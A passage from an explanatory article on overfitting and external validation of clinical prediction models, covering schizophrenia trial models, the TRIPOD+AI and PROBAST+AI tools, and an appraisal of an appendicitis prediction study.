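| Closely matched to the development patients | 623 | 8.3% | 0.78 |
| Distantly related | 431 | 17.2% | 0.75 |

The models lost about twice as much performance in patients who differed more from the development population as in closely matched patients, so differences between populations clearly matter. But overfitting is a more likely cause of the loss in closely matched patients.

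Four studies in Sun and colleagues' recent review tested their models externally. The AUC fell in three of them, from 0.795 to 0.765, from 0.877 to 0.813 and from 0.814 to 0.725, and rose slightly in the fourth, from 0.777 to 0.782. All these reviews cover only models that someone chose to test and report, and nobody knows how the untested majority would have performed.

A model can also fail in new patients when it has few features. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study, published in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*, of a model that estimates health risks in pregnancy. Its developers trained it on public datasets from Asia, using age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose, temperature and three values derived from such measurements. The AUC fell from 0.964 in internal testing to 0.865 in 382 records from three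 Nigerian hospitals. Calibration worsened more, with the average gap between predicted and observed risks rising from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points.

With so few features, too many candidates is an unlikely explanation. The choice of training data made a large difference. In Nigeria, models trained on one public source had an AUC of 0.920, and models trained on another had 0.816. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUC was only 0.581, though this estimate is imprecise (interval 0.430 to 0.732). The narrower case mix probably explains some of that drop.

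### The schizophrenia trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known recent demonstration of a model failing in new patients. It extends the 2018 analysis of five antipsychotic drug trials described at the start. The researchers used data from 1,513 patients to predict who would have only mild symptoms, or none, after four weeks. 517 patients (34%) met this definition of remission.

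The models had 217 candidate features. These included symptom scores, psychiatric history, blood and urine tests, and interactions between each feature and whether the patient received the drug or a placebo. The main method was elastic net, which the researchers tested in four ways:

| Test patients | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
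| Held-out patients from the same trial (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Random forests and other definitions of improvement gave the same pattern.

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The patients may have differed too much between trials, since one trial enrolled teenagers, another enrolled older adults, and a third enrolled people in their first episode of illness. The trials may not have recorded the features that matter, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on the context of each trial, including its recruitment methods and treatment protocol. A model can't learn the effect of something that is the same for everyone in its training data. For example, if a trial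 admits every patient to hospital for the first two weeks, its data contain no information about patients treated at home during that time.

Two-thirds of the fall, from 0.72 to 0.60, occurred within single trials, so context can't be the whole explanation. The 0.60 may also be too high. The researchers tried 400 combinations of penalty settings and reported the cross-validated result of the best one, so they tuned and scored the models on the same folds. This can inflate results in small trials, and the smallest had only 99 patients, 24 of them in remission. The remaining fall from 0.60 to 0.54 therefore probably overstates the effect of moving to another trial.

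The models also had very little data for so many features. Even the largest combination of four trials had 493 remissions, or 2.3 per candidate feature. Hieronymus and colleagues showed that adding noise features was enough to reproduce the failure. They also tested whether a shorter list would work across trials, combining five kinds of model and giving them 33 features, mainly individual symptom scores. When they left out each of 18 trials in turn, 16 of the results fell within the range expected for random samples of the same size. In three further trials, models trained on 4,384 patients had a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

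This is good evidence that a model can work across trials despite their differences. The results from the 18 trials may be slightly too high, because preliminary analyses influenced the choice of features and the researchers tuned some settings on all 18. The three further trials weren't used for tuning, but they had fewer dropouts and no placebo groups, which may have made their patients' outcomes easier to predict.

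Another group got similar results with different data. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, models trained on 594 people with established schizophrenia or 323 in their first episode predicted remission after three months. Each model kept a modest balanced accuracy of about 0.64 to 0.66 when tested on the other cohort, at a different stage of illness, and versions with only eight or nine features did about as well. Having too many features for the number of patients is therefore the more convincing explanation for most of the 2024 failure, with context playing a smaller part.

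### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask

Readers can't judge overfitting if a paper leaves out how many features the researchers tried. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what authors should report about a prediction model, whether they used regression or machine learning. It was published by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, and updates a 22-item checklist from 2015. Several of its items bear directly on overfitting. Authors should:

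- explain how they arrived at the sample size and why it was sufficient
- describe how they chose the candidate features, including any selection before modelling
- report every step in building the model, including tuning and internal validation
- give the full model, so that other researchers can calculate predictions and test it.

Papers often omit the information a reader needs to calculate a patient's exact risk. In Sun and colleagues' review, only four of the 17 studies provided it.

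Following the TRIPOD-AI checklist makes a paper easier to judge but doesn't make the model better. Jiang and colleagues state that they followed it, yet they based their sample size argument on the features left after selection.

Reviewers and other readers use PROBAST+AI to judge how far they can trust a model. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied the tool, describes 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both parts cover the participants, features, outcome and analysis. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains that the first part rates the quality of development and the second rates the risk that the reported performance is biased. A poor rating in any of the four areas makes that part's overall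 rating poor.

The analysis questions matter most for overfitting. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, they cover sample size, validation, missing data, leakage and the steps taken against overfitting. A reader should compare the number of events with the total number of candidate features, then check whether the researchers screened features one at a time against the outcome and, if so, whether they repeated that screening during validation.

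There is some evidence that such questions identify models that will perform worse on new patients than they did in development. Venema and colleagues applied a six-question version of the original PROBAST to the 556 externally tested cardiovascular models. The questions cover outcome assessment, events per variable, continuous features, missing data, screening features one at a time and correction for optimism. A model with a single fault is rated at high risk of bias. Models at high risk had a median loss in discrimination of 11.7% in external tests, compared with 0.9% for models at low risk. With these losses, a development AUC of 0.80 would fall to 0.765 for a high-risk model and 0.797 for a low-risk one.

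The low-risk group had only 20 models, and just 28 of their external tests reported both the original and external AUCs. A small drop in AUC also doesn't prove that a model predicts well, because it may only mean that the original AUC was less inflated.

The overall rating is of limited use because nearly every model fails. Reviewers rated 527 of the 556 models at high risk with the short version, and 98 of the 102 models they checked with the full tool. Models with fewer faults generally lost less performance, so readers learn more from the individual answers than from the final label. However, reviewers can disagree on those answers. Before discussion, pairs of trained reviewers agreed 49% to 97% of the time, depending on the question.

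### Appraising an appendicitis model

*Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* (Gökmen, Kajti and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clear case because it reports its own weaknesses. The researchers used records of 500 adults who had their appendix removed at one Turkish hospital between 2021 and 2025. They wanted to predict before surgery whether the appendix was gangrenous or perforated, as it was in 111 patients. The 50 candidate features included symptoms, examination findings and routine blood tests, and each needed one parameter.

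| Question | What the study did | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers count every candidate? | They counted all 50, although the final model kept 30 | Yes |
| Were there enough events? | 111 events, or 2.2 per candidate; about 340 needed | No |
| Did validation repeat the feature selection? | The lasso selected features again in each training set | Yes |
| Did they tune and score on different patients? | They used nested cross-validation | Yes |
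| Did the features come from before the outcome? | All came from before surgery, but some may have followed treatment with fluids or antibiotics | Probably |
| Was the test on later patients large enough? | 101 patients, 21 of them with the event | No |

The researchers calculated after the fact that they would have needed about 1,540 patients. They assumed a Cox-Snell R² of 0.25, which is consistent with the model's cross-validated performance. At that R², 500 patients support only 16 parameters. Even 1,540 is probably too low, since Pavlou and colleagues' correction for high AUCs would raise it to more than 2,300.

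The study sensibly excluded albumin, because some patients had no result, and scans, because doctors had ordered them only for certain patients. Neither decision required looking at the outcomes. But the study had no registered protocol, so readers can't check whether the researchers fixed the list of 50 features in advance.

Without shrinkage, a 50-parameter regression in this cohort would have an expected calibration slope of about 0.74. The lasso did better, with a slope of 0.90 in the main nested cross-validation and an average of 1.03 when the researchers repeated the procedure ten times with different folds. The 95% interval for the main estimate was 0.72 to 1.08, so the true slope remains uncertain.

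The penalty can't supply the missing information about each feature. C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, had a median of 79 mg/L in patients with the event and 29 mg/L in the others, yet it was left out of the final model. The lasso kept it in only 34% of bootstrap samples, probably because other features carry much of the same information. Leaving it out may do little harm to the predictions, but it makes the list of selected features a poor guide to what matters in appendicitis. Gökmen and colleagues kept the penalty fixed in the bootstrap samples, which they acknowledge may make the selection look more stable than it is.

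Individual predictions are probably unstable too. In an ordinary regression with 50 features and 500 patients, each prediction typically has an effective sample size of about ten, so a predicted risk of 20% would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The lasso should reduce this, but the study didn't measure by how much.

Nested cross-validation removes tuning bias from the AUC of 0.861, and the ten repetitions give a more stable average of 0.856. The development and evaluation parts of PROBAST+AI therefore lead to different conclusions. The cohort was too small to build a reliable 50-parameter model, but the reported AUC is probably close to what a model built from this cohort would achieve in similar patients.

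The published interval of 0.828 to 0.892 is too narrow because the researchers resampled the finished predictions without refitting the models. Nested cross-validation can't make up for the small cohort or replace a test at another hospital.

The test on later patients adds little evidence. The researchers rebuilt the model on patients from 2021 to 2024 and applied it to those from 2025. The AUC was 0.859, but the calibration intercept was −0.383, which they interpret as systematic overprediction. Chance could easily explain that intercept. Its interval was about ±0.29 in all 500 patients and would be roughly ±0.65 with only 21 events.

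They also set a risk threshold that caught 95.6% of complicated cases in the earlier patients. In 2025 it caught 19 of 21, or 90.5%, and catching one more would have raised that to 95%.

When the researchers used the surgeon's overall judgement of severity as the outcome instead of the pathologist's diagnosis, the AUC rose to 0.998. An AUC that high is usually a reason to look for leakage. The surgeon may have known the examination findings and blood results that the model used, so these features could have influenced the surgeon's judgement. The pathologist's diagnosis is a safer outcome, although the records don't show whether pathologists knew the clinical findings.

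The most useful comparison is with the existing Appendicitis Inflammatory Response (AIR) bedside score. Its points were not fitted to these 500 patients, so overfitting to them cannot have inflated its AUC of 0.841. The new model's AUC was 0.020 higher (interval −0.011 to 0.054), but in the 2025 patients AIR had the higher AUC, 0.872 against 0.859. The new model had a higher net benefit at a 20% treatment threshold (0.162 against 0.126), but the researchers added that analysis afterwards and call it exploratory. They conclude that doctors should not use the model without further validation. Until a larger study shows a clear advantage, a hospital has little reason to replace a simple score with a 30-feature model.
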